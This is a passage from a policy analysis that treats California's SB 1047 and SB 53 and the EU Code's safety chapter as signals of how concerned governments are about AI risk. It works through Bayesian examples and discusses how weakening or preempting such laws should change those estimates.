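### Three rules compared

This table rates what each kind of evidence suggests about the cost of three rules:

| Evidence | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Safety chapter of the EU Code | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying spending | Unknown; filings don't give amounts for each bill | Unknown, for the same reason | Unknown; the EU register covers all topics together | Poor |
| Companies' positions | High; Google, Meta and OpenAI objected | Low; Anthropic endorsed it | Moderate; companies resisted outside evaluation | Fair, and best for single clauses |
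| Decisions to sign | None to observe | None to observe | Bearable; most frontier developers signed, but Meta refused | Poor for the level of cost |
| Cost estimates | Possibly high; it could have delayed releases | Low for paperwork, uncertain for promised tests | Uncertain; the well-known 17% figure is older than the Code | Good for paperwork, poor for delay |
| Cost to the government | Probably high, but the governor declined to pay it | Low; little opposition remained | Moderate; American pressure and requests for delay | Poor; mostly judgement |
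| Outcome | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Commission can enforce the underlying law since August 2026 | Certain |

SB 1047 would probably have been the most informative of the three if it had become law. The companies' letters and the bill's power to hold back a release are fairly different kinds of evidence, and both suggest a high cost.

Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is some evidence that he was not concerned about AI safety. If concerned governors sign a costly bill 60% of the time and unconcerned ones 15%, a veto lowers the estimated probability that a governor is concerned from 30% to 17%. That estimate may be too low for Newsom, because a concerned governor could also veto a bill he thought badly designed. The legislature did pass the bill, which is some evidence that its members were concerned. That evidence would be weaker if they had expected the veto,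 because legislators who don't expect a bill to become law can vote for it without worrying about its cost.

SB 53's low cost is hard to interpret because the meaning of a cheap rule depends on whether other governments pass any rule at all. In the example above, a cheap rule lowers the estimate to 17% only because every government passes some rule. Suppose instead that concerned governments pass a costly rule 60% of the time, a cheap one 35% and nothing 5%, and that unconcerned governments do so 15%, 35% and 50% of the time. A cheap rule then leaves the estimate at 30%, and passing nothing lowers it to 4%. SB 53 may therefore show little more than that California doesn't ignore the subject.

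The Code's safety chapter falls between the two. The Commission resisted some of the industry's demands, but it needed companies to sign, and most of the companies that bear the cost are foreign. An official in Washington could take these facts as a sign that the Commission is concerned about catastrophe or that it wants to control American technology companies.

### When a government weakens its own rule

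After another government passes a rule, a foreign government should keep revising its estimate of how concerned that government is. Suppose that seeing a costly rule pass raised its estimate of the chance of serious concern from 30% to 63%. Suppose also that concerned governments weaken such rules within two years 20% of the time, and unconcerned ones 50% of the time. If the rule survives those two years, the estimate rises to 73%. If the government weakens it, the estimate falls to 41%, which is still above the original 30%.

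The timing of a change also matters. New York weakened the RAISE Act before any company had to comply, so an observer should judge the state mainly by the final text. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with one based mostly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". But xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the original, so the change may reflect the pressure on Colorado more than what its legislators wanted.

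SB 53 could also lose force even if California doesn't amend it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law. A pending House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, although one of its sponsors proposed in November to let stricter state laws stand. If Congress replaced SB 53 with something weaker, a foreign government should lower its estimate of the federal government's concern but leave its estimate of California's unchanged.
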